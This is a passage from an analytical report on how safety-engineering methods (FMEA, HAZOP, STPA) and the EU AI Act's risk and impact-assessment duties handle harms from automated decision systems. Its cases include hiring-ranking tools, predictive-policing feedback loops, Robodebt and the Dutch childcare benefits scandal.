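Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the design of the system or by supplying adequate technical information. The vendor of the ranking tool would have to deal with a model that puts group B at a disadvantage, but not with an employer who refuses to answer letters from rejected applicants, because no change to the software could prevent that.

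Article 27 is meant to cover more of what happens when an organisation uses the system. It requires some of these organisations, which the Act calls deployers, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. They must describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
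- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with the tool would need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

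Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. This right is separate from the provider's risk management, and it serves a person who receives a correct decision better than another row in a risk table would.

These risk-management and assessment duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even once the duties apply, a European version of Robodebt might escape them. According to the Act's introduction, the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing by 26.

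### Are product-safety rules suitable for rights?

Lawmakers modelled the Act's system of technical standards on the one Europe uses for toys and lifts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the AI standards, with contributions from more than 1,000 experts. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following a standard is voluntary, but this presumption gives companies a strong reason to do so. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the standards were still unpublished after their deadline. Following the risk-management draft that DIN describes therefore does not yet give providers the presumption.

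Lawyers disagree about whether product-safety law is a suitable way to protect rights at all. The title of Almada and Petit's article places the Act "between the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights". The strongest argument for the approach is that it makes the company do the checking before anyone is hurt. Under rights law, a victim usually has to bring a case first, and rejected job applicants rarely know that they have one. Robodebt's recipients, for example, waited about four years for a court ruling.

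But product-safety law has its own idea of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost word for word the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for standards writers on how to deal with safety. In that guide, harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The Act adds fundamental rights to the list of things to protect but still treats risk as a matter of degree. An assessor who follows its definition closely will look for the probability and severity of an unlawful decision, which raises the problem of the ten letters in a million again.

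The lawfulness of a decision also depends more on the user than the safety of a product does. A badly insulated hairdryer is dangerous in any bathroom, but a tool that ranks job applicants might be lawful at one employer, where its criteria match the work, and unlawful at another that uses it to fill quite different jobs. A standard for the tool therefore cannot determine in advance whether each employer's use is lawful.

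Defenders of risk tables can reply that nobody expects a table to catch unlawful decisions. Legally, they are correct. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act but not with other laws, so a court can still find that the employer broke equality law. Product rules can therefore add to the protection of rights without replacing it. In practice, much depends on whether employers understand this limit. A hiring manager who sees a conformity mark on the software may well assume that a lawyer has already approved the decisions.

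### Impact assessments compared with hazard analysis

An impact assessment and a hazard analysis can cover the same system and produce quite different documents.

| | Hazard analysis | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A function, a deviation or an unwanted event | A planned use of the system |
| Traces | Causes and effects, step by step, to possible controls | The groups affected, the harms they may suffer, human oversight and complaints |
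| Tends to omit | Whether the purpose is lawful; reasons and appeals when the outcome is correct | How a particular design choice causes harm; whether the controls work |

In a HAZOP of Robodebt, the team might have stated the design intention as "the income for each fortnight is what the person earned in that fortnight". The guide word MORE would have prompted it to ask when the calculated income could exceed the real one, which anybody who had done seasonal work could have answered. The team would have found the averaging error quickly. If it had instead written "the income for each fortnight is the annual income divided by 26", it would have missed the error. With either wording, it would have had no particular reason to ask whether the letters explained the debt.

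An impact assessment would have prompted that kind of question. Its writers would have had to name the people affected, among them casual workers and people with disabilities, and say who checked the program's results and how a recipient could complain. But they could easily have missed the averaging, because a description of the process might say only that the department "compares reported income with tax records". Under complaints, they could also have written only "recipients can submit evidence online", where a hazard analyst would have asked what happens if recipients do not.

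So there is a good case for doing both the impact assessment and the HAZOP, and using each to raise questions for the other. Every group in the impact assessment could become a starting point for the HAZOP, and every control in the hazard table could list a person accountable for it. Neither document necessarily covers the legal basis. The existing procedure that comes closest to covering it is probably the *data protection impact assessment*, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and the requirement applies to simple automation as well as to AI.

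The organisation responsible for the system also writes all these documents, which is a weakness. Under Article 27, the deployer must send its results to a supervisory authority but can start without the authority's approval. Research for Nouws's dissertation followed a group of Dutch public bodies for a year as they tried to give the public more control over government algorithms. The group produced a register of algorithms, a governance framework, conditions for suppliers and guidance on handling objections. These made staff more aware of the risks and clarified who was responsible for what. But colleagues worried about the extra work, and the group left some difficult terms undefined, including the "fundamental change" that requires a new check. By the end, the group was dealing mostly with internal procedures, and the role of citizens was still unclear.

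## Why do effects on society as a whole fall outside the analysis?

An employer can write a thorough hazard table and impact assessment for its own use of the ranking tool and still leave out what happens when hundreds of employers use it. Every hazard analysis has a *system boundary*, which usually falls where the team's control ends. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates this with a company that repairs a roof. The company can put up a fence to stop its workers falling off that roof, but it does not control the roof next door.

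The rule is sensible, because listing a hazard the team can't act on only makes the table longer. The ranking tool's vendor can change the model, and the employer can change how recruiters use the tool, but neither can decide how many other employers buy it or how long people in the region stay out of work. Each team can therefore have a good reason to leave these effects out, and if every team does, they won't be in any table.

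### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest suffers, and illustrates them with a biased facial recognition system.

- *Individual harm* affects an identifiable person, such as someone who suffers discrimination because the system misidentified them.
- *Collective harm* is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, here the people of colour whose faces the system scans.
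- *Societal harm* affects an interest that everybody shares, including people whom the system never scans. In this case it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

With the ranking tool, one applicant's lost interview is an individual harm, and group B's 14 lost interviews are a collective harm. If hiring becomes less open to people like those in group B, that is a societal harm, and members of group A also have reason to object to it.

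The distinction between shared and individual interests matters in practice, even if a shared interest is only the sum of individual ones, because the law mostly relies on individuals to complain. Smuha points out that even people who know a system has harmed them may find the harm too small to justify a lawsuit, or may have consented. Someone may be content to let a company analyse their personal data, but a political campaign could use what the company learns to manipulate other voters, and the election result affects everyone.

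An FMEA can record the first two kinds of harm if the team thinks of them. Societal harm is harder to record, and it can arise in at least four ways: small harms add up, many organisations rely on the same model, predictions change the data for later models, and effects appear long after release.

### Small harms across many decisions

Suppose 500 employers use the ranking tool and each leaves group B 14 interviews short. Together they withhold 7,000 interviews, but each employer's table contains only its own 14.

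*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a real product, using data from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all applications combined, no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers analyzed positions separately, Black applicants fell below it in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and the disadvantage was statistically significant. If those 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. The true number is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record.

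Harm can also build up in one person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an imagined user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A tester who checks the answers one at a time would pass them all. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, without evidence of how often it happens. They also acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, since the chatbot may isolate people, or people who are already isolated may turn to it.

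*Collective Societal Risks*, Lund's analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that European regulation has a similar gap. Regulators mostly act when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, but the rankings and recommendations that gradually change people's behaviour are often lawful.

### The same model at many employers

A rejected applicant normally hopes that the next employer will decide differently. If both employers use the same model, applying elsewhere may not help much. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed measuring this by counting the people who are rejected everywhere and comparing that number with the number expected if each decision were independent.

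In the pymetrics data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate per position was 41.8%, so four independent decisions would leave about 3% with no recommendation (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is also more than chance would predict, though the group is small. One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so one poor performance can count against the applicant at every employer that uses the product.

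These figures don't show that the rejections were mistakes. Careful employers will tend to agree about weaker applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, whose decisions were statistically independent. But the experimenters had designed those applicants to be about equally appealing, so the companies had less reason to agree.

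Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure measures exclusion, not error. An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*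 (2023), measured errors and found that every model failed on the same case more often than chance would predict.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about employers sharing one algorithm. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. Under a shared algorithm, once one firm hires the top candidate, the second moves to the top of the next firm's list. Sharing may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine. However, they accept that using different algorithms can gather more information about candidates and give unfamiliar kinds of people more of a chance.

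Their argument about numbers is convincing for a single round of hiring, but if the same ten people miss out every year, they face long-term unemployment, which makes employers even less likely to interview them. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. But a bank may lend to everyone whose score is high enough, so if all banks adopt the same score, the number of people who can't borrow at all could rise.

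### Predictions that change the data

Decisions can also affect the data developers use to train later models. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

A simplified version of their model has two districts with equal crime. District A starts with 10 recorded incidents and district B with 9. Each day, one patrol goes to the district with more records, and every second day it records an incident there. The first patrol goes to A, and since only A's total can then grow, every later patrol goes there too. After 100 days, A has 60 recorded incidents and B still has 9, which makes it look as if A has more than six times as much crime.

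An FMEA of the prediction model would not reveal this. The function would be something like "predict which district will have more recorded incidents", and the natural control would be to compare the predictions with new records. The model would keep passing this check because the incidents are real, the police enter them correctly, and A does have more of them on record. The loop also doesn't fit into a single row of the FMEA, because the effect of today's prediction is an extra record in A, which helps to cause tomorrow's prediction. A team could add the failure mode "records do not reflect crime", but it would probably do so only if its boundary included the patrols as well as the software.

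In the full model, the police choose a district at random, with probability equal to its share of the records. If the districts have equal crime, their long-run shares of patrols depend on the starting records and on luck. If A starts with 10 records and the other district with 9, A's share would settle between about 30% and 75% in most runs, and collecting more data would not bring it back to half. If the chance of finding crime on a visit is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the district with 11% eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

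Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover, in proportion to how often police visit the district. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime, both districts then gain records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The correction works only if some patrols go to B. In the simplified version, where A gets every patrol, it would discard every new incident and leave the records at 10 and 9.

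Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 57% of the patrols. When the uncorrected model used only incidents that patrols had discovered, it sent every patrol to that district. With the correction, the share settled close to 57%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the uncorrected model's distortion but did not eliminate it. The correction also improved a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product, although its predictions remained noisy. These results assume that police discoveries and residents' reports reflect the true crime rate, and they warn that the correction might not work otherwise.

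Similar loops can arise wherever an organisation, like the Dutch tax administration, learns only from the cases it selects. An employer, for example, finds out how well people work only if it hires them.

### Effects that appear years later

Some effects appear only after the project team has moved on, and they may appear in a different organisation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that hidden risks often surface only when people use a system under conditions nobody had modelled.

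In the master's thesis *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems*, Pel (2022) studied the Dutch benefits system, in which several agencies use software to apply different laws to the same person's income. If the government changes one law without updating the others, the person may lose money even though every program works correctly. Pel calls such consequences *ripple effects*. Each agency evaluates its own law or service, so the people who could correct the combined effect may never learn of it. An FMEA of one agency's software has the same limitation, even if the agency repeats it every year.

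### Models with no particular purpose

A team that analyses the ranking tool knows that it ranks applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, cannot foresee every use and so cannot list all the effects. People use such models to summarise contracts, write software and assess CVs. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this difficulty and adds that a flaw in one popular model can affect many users at once. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), treats systemic risks from widespread use as a separate category from misuse and malfunction.

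Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its overall risk to be evaluated, and proposes a separate operational design domain and risk assessment for each application. This gives analysts definite functions to examine, but each assessment covers only one application. If a bank, a hospital and an employer all build on the same model, each could do a competent assessment and still treat a shared flaw as a local problem.

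Even these separate assessments may not be possible yet. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) concludes that no adequate method exists for assessing general-purpose models in particular police tasks. It recommends that police forces stop using these models in operations until one does, because staff come to depend on a system, which makes it hard to withdraw.

Developers publish little that would help analysts assess effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from independent evaluators. The developers' reporting on social impact was sparse, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Independent evaluators covered bias more thoroughly, but only developers can say with authority where their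 data came from or what working conditions their content moderators have. The study assessed what developers and evaluators report about the models themselves, and left out effects on inequality and employment because those depend on how people use the models.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests studying the society as well as the model, using indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks and how well it could cope with them. The same model could pose a greater risk in one country than in another, and an assessment of the model alone would not show this difference.

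### Is it a fault to have a boundary?

A safety engineer could reasonably reply that no method covers everything and that analysis needs a boundary. Without one, engineers would never finish studying hazards and start putting safeguards in place. A hazard analysis of a car's brakes, for example, leaves out traffic congestion, and engineers don't regard this as a defect.

This is a good defence of FMEA, but it assumes that somebody else is dealing with effects outside its boundary. Cities employ traffic planners, who count cars and can change the roads, but there is no obvious equivalent for hiring software. Smuha suggests borrowing from environmental law, which deals with a similar problem because a river can become polluted even if nobody can prove that a particular factory harmed them. Public bodies would gather and publish independent information about the effects of AI, the public could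 comment on impact assessments, and people could go to court without showing that they had been harmed themselves.

### Looking for harm after release

The pymetrics study shows that such monitoring could reveal how applicants rejected by one employer fared at others, which no single employer could have known. But the study depended on a vendor that was willing to share its data, and Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage others from doing the same. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to access such data, and they want government agencies to track how many employers rely on the same vendor. Monitoring also takes time. The applications date from 2018 to 2022, and the results appeared in 2026, too late to help those applicants.

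Monitoring can also give false reassurance if it relies on the system's own data. In the example with two districts, a police force that checked its predictions against its own records would keep seeing them confirmed. It would need an outside measure, such as a survey of crime victims or some patrols sent to districts at random.

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many organisations, so a team can learn from them about problems that others have already had. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses such reports to work out which kinds of harm deserve attention first, and ranks political and physical harms highest. Its method needs only a ranking of how severe the harms are, which avoids some of the false precision of an RPN. But a database contains only what somebody has noticed and reported. If ten employers reject a person for the same hidden reason, that person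 has probably seen ten ordinary rejections and has no incident to report.

Simulations could in principle give a warning before release. *System-dynamics models* represent how quantities affect one another over time, including in loops, which an FMEA table cannot do. Ensign and colleagues' model is similar but simpler, and it both explained the problem and led to a correction. It had the advantage of following only one quantity, recorded incidents, in two places. The evidence that simulations work for larger systems is much weaker. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) proposes managing harmful feedback with control engineering methods and long-term audits, but this is a conceptual design. Pel designed a simulation of individual citizens, officials and programmers to explore how ripple effects arise in the Dutch benefits system, but reports in the thesis that it did not serve this purpose.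 Pel had more success with Leveson's ideas about system safety, which led to the simpler explanation that nobody was in charge of making sure the laws and agencies worked together.

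## Does analysing the whole system of control solve the problem?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the main alternative to looking for broken parts, is a method for finding gaps in control like the one Pel described, ideally before they harm anyone. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

Leveson and Thomas argue that studying a system part by part works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together. They give the example of rental cars on ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as a parked car does on a moving ferry. The cars, the devices and the ferries all worked properly, but the devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

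STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a *process model*, which represents the state of that process. In Thomas's diagram of the Mars Polar Lander, the software shut off the engines because its process model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly to include regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture as well as direct commands.

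Analysing the whole system of control can change the remedy. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best solution was to reprogram the simulator rather than buy stronger pedals or blame the pilots. Similarly, an employer whose recruiters make poor decisions might first ask what the recruiters can see.

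### Four steps, applied to the ranking tool

STPA begins with the *losses*, which are any outcomes that the stakeholders find unacceptable. A team can therefore list a lost opportunity alongside an injury. For the applicant-ranking tool, it might choose two:

- L1: Suitable applicants lose interviews because of the group they belong to.
- L2: Applicants lose a job because nobody corrects a mistake in time.

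The team then describes the hazards, here as states of the whole hiring process:

- H1: The hiring process ranks applicants from group B below equally qualified applicants from group A (leads to L1).
- H2: The hiring process cannot correct a wrong rejection before the employer fills the job (leads to L2).

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing hazards, because it hides what the danger is. The same advice would apply to "unfair". Avoiding the word makes the team say exactly what they mean, although somebody still has to define "equally qualified". Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must meet. For H2, the hiring process must be able to correct a wrong rejection while the job is still open.

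In the second step, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. The table shows a simple version for the ranking tool.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Employers | Issues guidance, investigates | Complaints |
| Vendor | Ranking model | Chooses training data, releases new versions | Accuracy on past hiring records |
| Employer | Recruiters | Sets rules for using the scores, reviews complaints | Vacancies filled, complaints |
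| Recruiter | Applicants | Invites or rejects them | How well the invited applicants do |

The feedback column is the most useful part of the table. The recruiter never hears about a rejected applicant who would have done well. The vendor compares the model with managers' past choices, which may have been biased. Nobody in the table receives the selection rates for the two groups. An FMEA team would notice this gap only if it had listed "report selection rates" as a function. Here, the team has to ask what every controller can find out.

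The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*. The team considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vendor does not compare the two groups' scores before releasing a model trained on biased records | H1 |
| Given | The recruiter rejects applicants for their low scores when the model underrates group B | H1 |
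| Mistimed | The employer reviews a complaint after filling the job | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The employer stops checking selection rates after one round, while the vendor keeps retraining the model | H1 |

In the last step, the team works out *loss scenarios*, which explain why somebody would take an unsafe action. The recruiter may believe that the scores measure ability, when they predict whom past managers would have hired. Nothing corrects this belief, because applicants with low scores never reach an interview. A good instruction can also be impossible to follow, for example if the employer tells recruiters to read the low-ranked CVs but sets a daily target that leaves no time for it.

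These scenarios suggest a remedy that the earlier FMEA rows did not. In each round, the employer could interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random. This would take some staff time, but the recruiter and the vendor would learn something about the people the tool rejects.

So far, the team has not had to decide whether the bias rates a 2 or a 10 for occurrence. It also has not had to assume that harm follows a chain of events, that the system divides neatly into parts, or that its specification is correct. But it has had to choose which losses to consider and decide where the system ends.

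Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, analysts using STPA found every cause identified with the older methods and many more, at a much lower cost. These claims deserve some caution because Leveson developed STPA and their handbook refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays a benefit that helps parents with the cost of childcare. From the late 2000s, and more intensively from about 2014, it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, often because of small errors in their paperwork. Dobbe puts the number at more than 26,000 families. According to *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, a master's thesis (Enbergs, 2024), parents had to repay sums that often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their jobs, their marriages or custody of their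 children. The administration had also singled out families with dual nationality or a non-Dutch background. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised €30,000 to each person wrongly accused.

The administration relied partly on statistical risk models and partly on FSV, a database it used from 2013 to 2020. FSV held "signals", which were reports that somebody might be committing fraud. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) uses STPA to examine how the administration handled these signals. It identifies three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

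One was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could add and update signals in the database, each following its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it, and the quality of the data declined. Enbergs's thesis adds that the division for small and medium-sized businesses officially owned the system, even though other divisions used it for large companies and for families.

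Another was a feedback loop around a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was on the list, the risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. People on the list therefore received more checks, which made it more likely that somebody would find fraud, rightly or wrongly. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

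The remaining mechanism was a misunderstanding about a tick box labelled "1x1". A tick meant a caseworker should assess the person's applications individually. But staff at the national debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, and refused a personal payment plan to anyone whose file had the tick. According to the thesis, these people had to repay the whole debt, without the relief others could get after 24 months.

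The tick box is the clearest example of what STPA can add. Separate FMEAs of the two offices would have found that each followed its own rules. Staff at the assessment office ticked the box when they should, and staff at the collection centre refused payment plans to everyone they believed had committed fraud. The harm arose because the two offices understood the tick differently. A HAZOP team could have discovered this by asking whether the tick might mean something OTHER THAN "check individually", but only if the team had included people from both offices. STPA gives analysts a reason to include people from both, because it requires them to describe what each controller believes.

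### What an analysis done with hindsight can show

Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome of the scandal when they analysed it. They took the 4.8-year average and the misread tick box from a 2021 investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, which had established both facts before anyone applied STPA. Enbergs acknowledges this in the thesis. Leveson has a separate method for investigating accidents, CAST, but Enbergs chose STPA to show designers how it could help them, and chose this scandal because it had a known outcome and plenty of documents.

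The study therefore shows that the concepts of STPA fit a welfare scandal well. It plausibly explains how separate offices, each doing its own job, trapped the same families. But it cannot show that a team using STPA in 2013 would have predicted the scandal. The developer's specification for FSV from October 2013 survives and lists 225 use cases. Researchers could ask some teams to analyse it with STPA and others with HAZOP, and compare which teams noticed the tick box. It would be difficult, however, to find Dutch participants who had never heard of the scandal.

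The analysis also excluded one of the main causes of the harm, a rule that let the administration reclaim the entire benefit, not just the excess, if parents had received more than they were entitled to. A family that received €10,000 but was entitled to €9,500 would have to pay back €10,000 instead of €500, even if the data had been perfect and the tick box correctly understood. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, allowed this at first. Enbergs treats the rule as a condition of the environment, because the people who design a database cannot change the law.

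STPA does allow a wider boundary. An analyst could add parliament and the Council of State to the diagram as controllers, and list "parliament passes a repayment rule that ignores the size of the error" as an unsafe control action. This would explain the scandal better. But an analyst at the tax administration would have no authority over either body, and employers leave the wider labour market out of their hazard tables for the same reason.

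### Risk scores for prescriptions

Two related studies applied STPA to a system that was still in use. Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, meant to reduce addiction and overdoses. In most states, doctors and pharmacists must check a score for a patient's risk of drug misuse before prescribing or dispensing certain medicines. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022) introduced the case. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) described it in more detail and added a second case, on facial recognition in police work.

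Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert carried out the prescription study. They had no access to the scoring software or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, state rules and published research. They grouped more than 30 possible losses into five categories: death or injury, unequal treatment of social groups, social and economic damage, worse health care, and pressure on patients to turn to crime or unsafe treatment.

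They also adapted the method. A risk score can be too high or too low, so they added this to the ways a control action can go wrong. More importantly, they treated model development itself as a control process, with the developers as the controller. "Define the objective" then becomes a control action, and a team can recognise a badly chosen objective as unsafe long before anyone uses the software.

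This helped them to question the proxy. The programmes are meant to prevent addiction and overdoses, but the scores are meant to reduce *diversion*, the sale of prescription drugs or their use for purposes the doctor did not intend. If a doctor refuses painkillers to a patient with a high score, fewer drugs can be diverted, but the patient may still be in pain and may buy something more dangerous on the street. Jatho and colleagues point out that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths rose. These figures, from a source dated January 2022, are consistent with their concern but cannot confirm it, because other causes, such as the spread of illicit fentanyl, also affected the number of deaths.

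The control diagram also highlighted the pressure on doctors. The system adds up the scores of all a doctor's patients, so a doctor who worries about that total has a reason to turn away a patient who needs treatment. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because the problem lies in how doctors respond to the scores.

Finally, the team considered how often the scores are wrong. They cite research by Kilby, who built a model from the same kinds of data as the commercial ones. Only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores were true positives, and they made up 37% of all the patients the model should have found. At those rates, the 1,000 highest-scoring patients out of 100,000 would include 110 true positives and 890 false positives, and the model would miss about 187 others it should have found. An FMEA could include these errors too, but the STPA links each one to what a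 doctor or pharmacist might do next.

Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed the mismatch between the goal and the proxy. They argue that the earlier discovery took substantial research, whereas the problem emerged in the first steps of STPA. That may well be true, but a team that has read the literature knows what to look for. Jatho and colleagues also suggest that STPA could have revealed the racial bias in the hospital software that predicted cost, which is plausible but untested.

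It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the method and how much to the team. In the facial recognition study, the team listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, an innocent person resembles a photograph, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and police arrest the person. Jatho and colleagues write that STPA produces such scenarios "mechanically". But they also observe that the results depend much more on the team's experts than in a conventional safety analysis, and that having a sociologist helped in both studies. People filling in an STPA table have to consider every action, but they still have to think of what to put in each cell.

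### A version of STPA for AI

*From Silos to Systems*, the source of the comparison with roof repairs, offers a guideline for analysts who have no training in system safety. Rismani and colleagues call it PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They developed it by applying STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. (*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) had tried both STPA and FMEA on an image generator.)

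PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but adds guidance for each. Analysts identify losses using published lists of algorithmic harm, regulations and work with affected communities, and they consider social harms as well as injuries and poor performance. For the image generators, these losses include the loss of creativity and diversity. Its guidance also includes drawing separate boundaries around data collection, model development and everyday use. Developers choose the data and model design but do not directly control what the model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would give them too little to act on. When analysts look for unsafe control actions, they consider bad design decisions, misuse and poor communication as well as malfunctions.

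The sepsis model shows why it helps to draw the diagram. If doctors are free to ignore the model's warning, the warning is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software controls the doctors and moves above them in the diagram. Responsibility for a mistake differs between the two cases, even though the code is the same. An employer could likewise ask whether its recruiters are free to ignore their tool's scores. If they have to invite the 176 applicants with the highest scores, the tool is in control, even if the employer says that humans oversee it.

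Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE lets analysts study the whole system, consider social factors, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes. The case studies illustrate all four benefits. For example, the diagram for one of the image generators showed that nobody reported back to the analyst who set the safety requirements for the training data. But there is little evidence that other people would get similar results. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments helped make the wording clearer. Rismani and colleagues did not compare the students' findings with those of people using another method.

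The sepsis study also shows how much the analysis depends on the list of losses. The study lists four: injury or death, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of patients' privacy. It has no separate entry for a warning that works less well for some groups of babies, although the list of harms that Shelby and Rismani helped to write has a category for systems that serve some groups worse. An analyst could treat this as part of injury or death, but might then never compare the groups.

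### The case for system safety

Dobbe makes the most general argument for using these methods on AI. Safety engineers have spent decades dealing with software that makes or guides decisions, and AI developers would otherwise have to relearn their lessons. One lesson is to check the requirements as well as the code. Dobbe quotes Leveson's observation that nearly all the serious accidents involving software over twenty years resulted from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

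Another lesson is that blame should not fall only on the person operating the system. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and most news reports focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. The official investigators faulted the driver but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and an inadequate safety culture. Dobbe expects similar mistakes with AI in public services, where an official may take the blame for a system they can hardly influence. Systems also tend to drift towards greater risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, so organisations need audits, investigations and ways for staff to report problems.

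Dobbe applies this thinking to the childcare scandal using four conditions for good control. A controller needs the ability to act, a way to observe the process, an adequate model of it, and a goal that includes safety. The tax administration could act, but it relied on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and did not know how its decisions affected families. Dobbe argues that if the administration had included the families' finances and health in its model of the process, it could have set a constraint that ruled out unjustified accusations.

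This convincingly describes what a good analysis would contain. It is less clear that STPA would have led the administration to carry one out, because somebody would first have had to decide to include the families' health in the model. Dobbe also supervised Enbergs's thesis and co-wrote both the childcare study and PHASE, so much of the support for using STPA on ethical and social harms comes from a small circle of researchers. That support would be stronger if people with no stake in the method had obtained similar results.

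### Someone still has to choose the losses

STPA can include any loss, but it gives no guidance on which losses to include. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define them. In 2014 the managers of the Dutch tax administration were under political pressure to catch fraudsters. Suppose they had chosen the loss "fraudsters keep public money". The team would then have looked for actions that let fraudsters escape, and might have listed "caseworker removes a person from the monitoring list too soon" as an unsafe control action. The remedy would have been to keep people on the list for longer, which would have made life worse for innocent parents even though every step of the analysis was correct.

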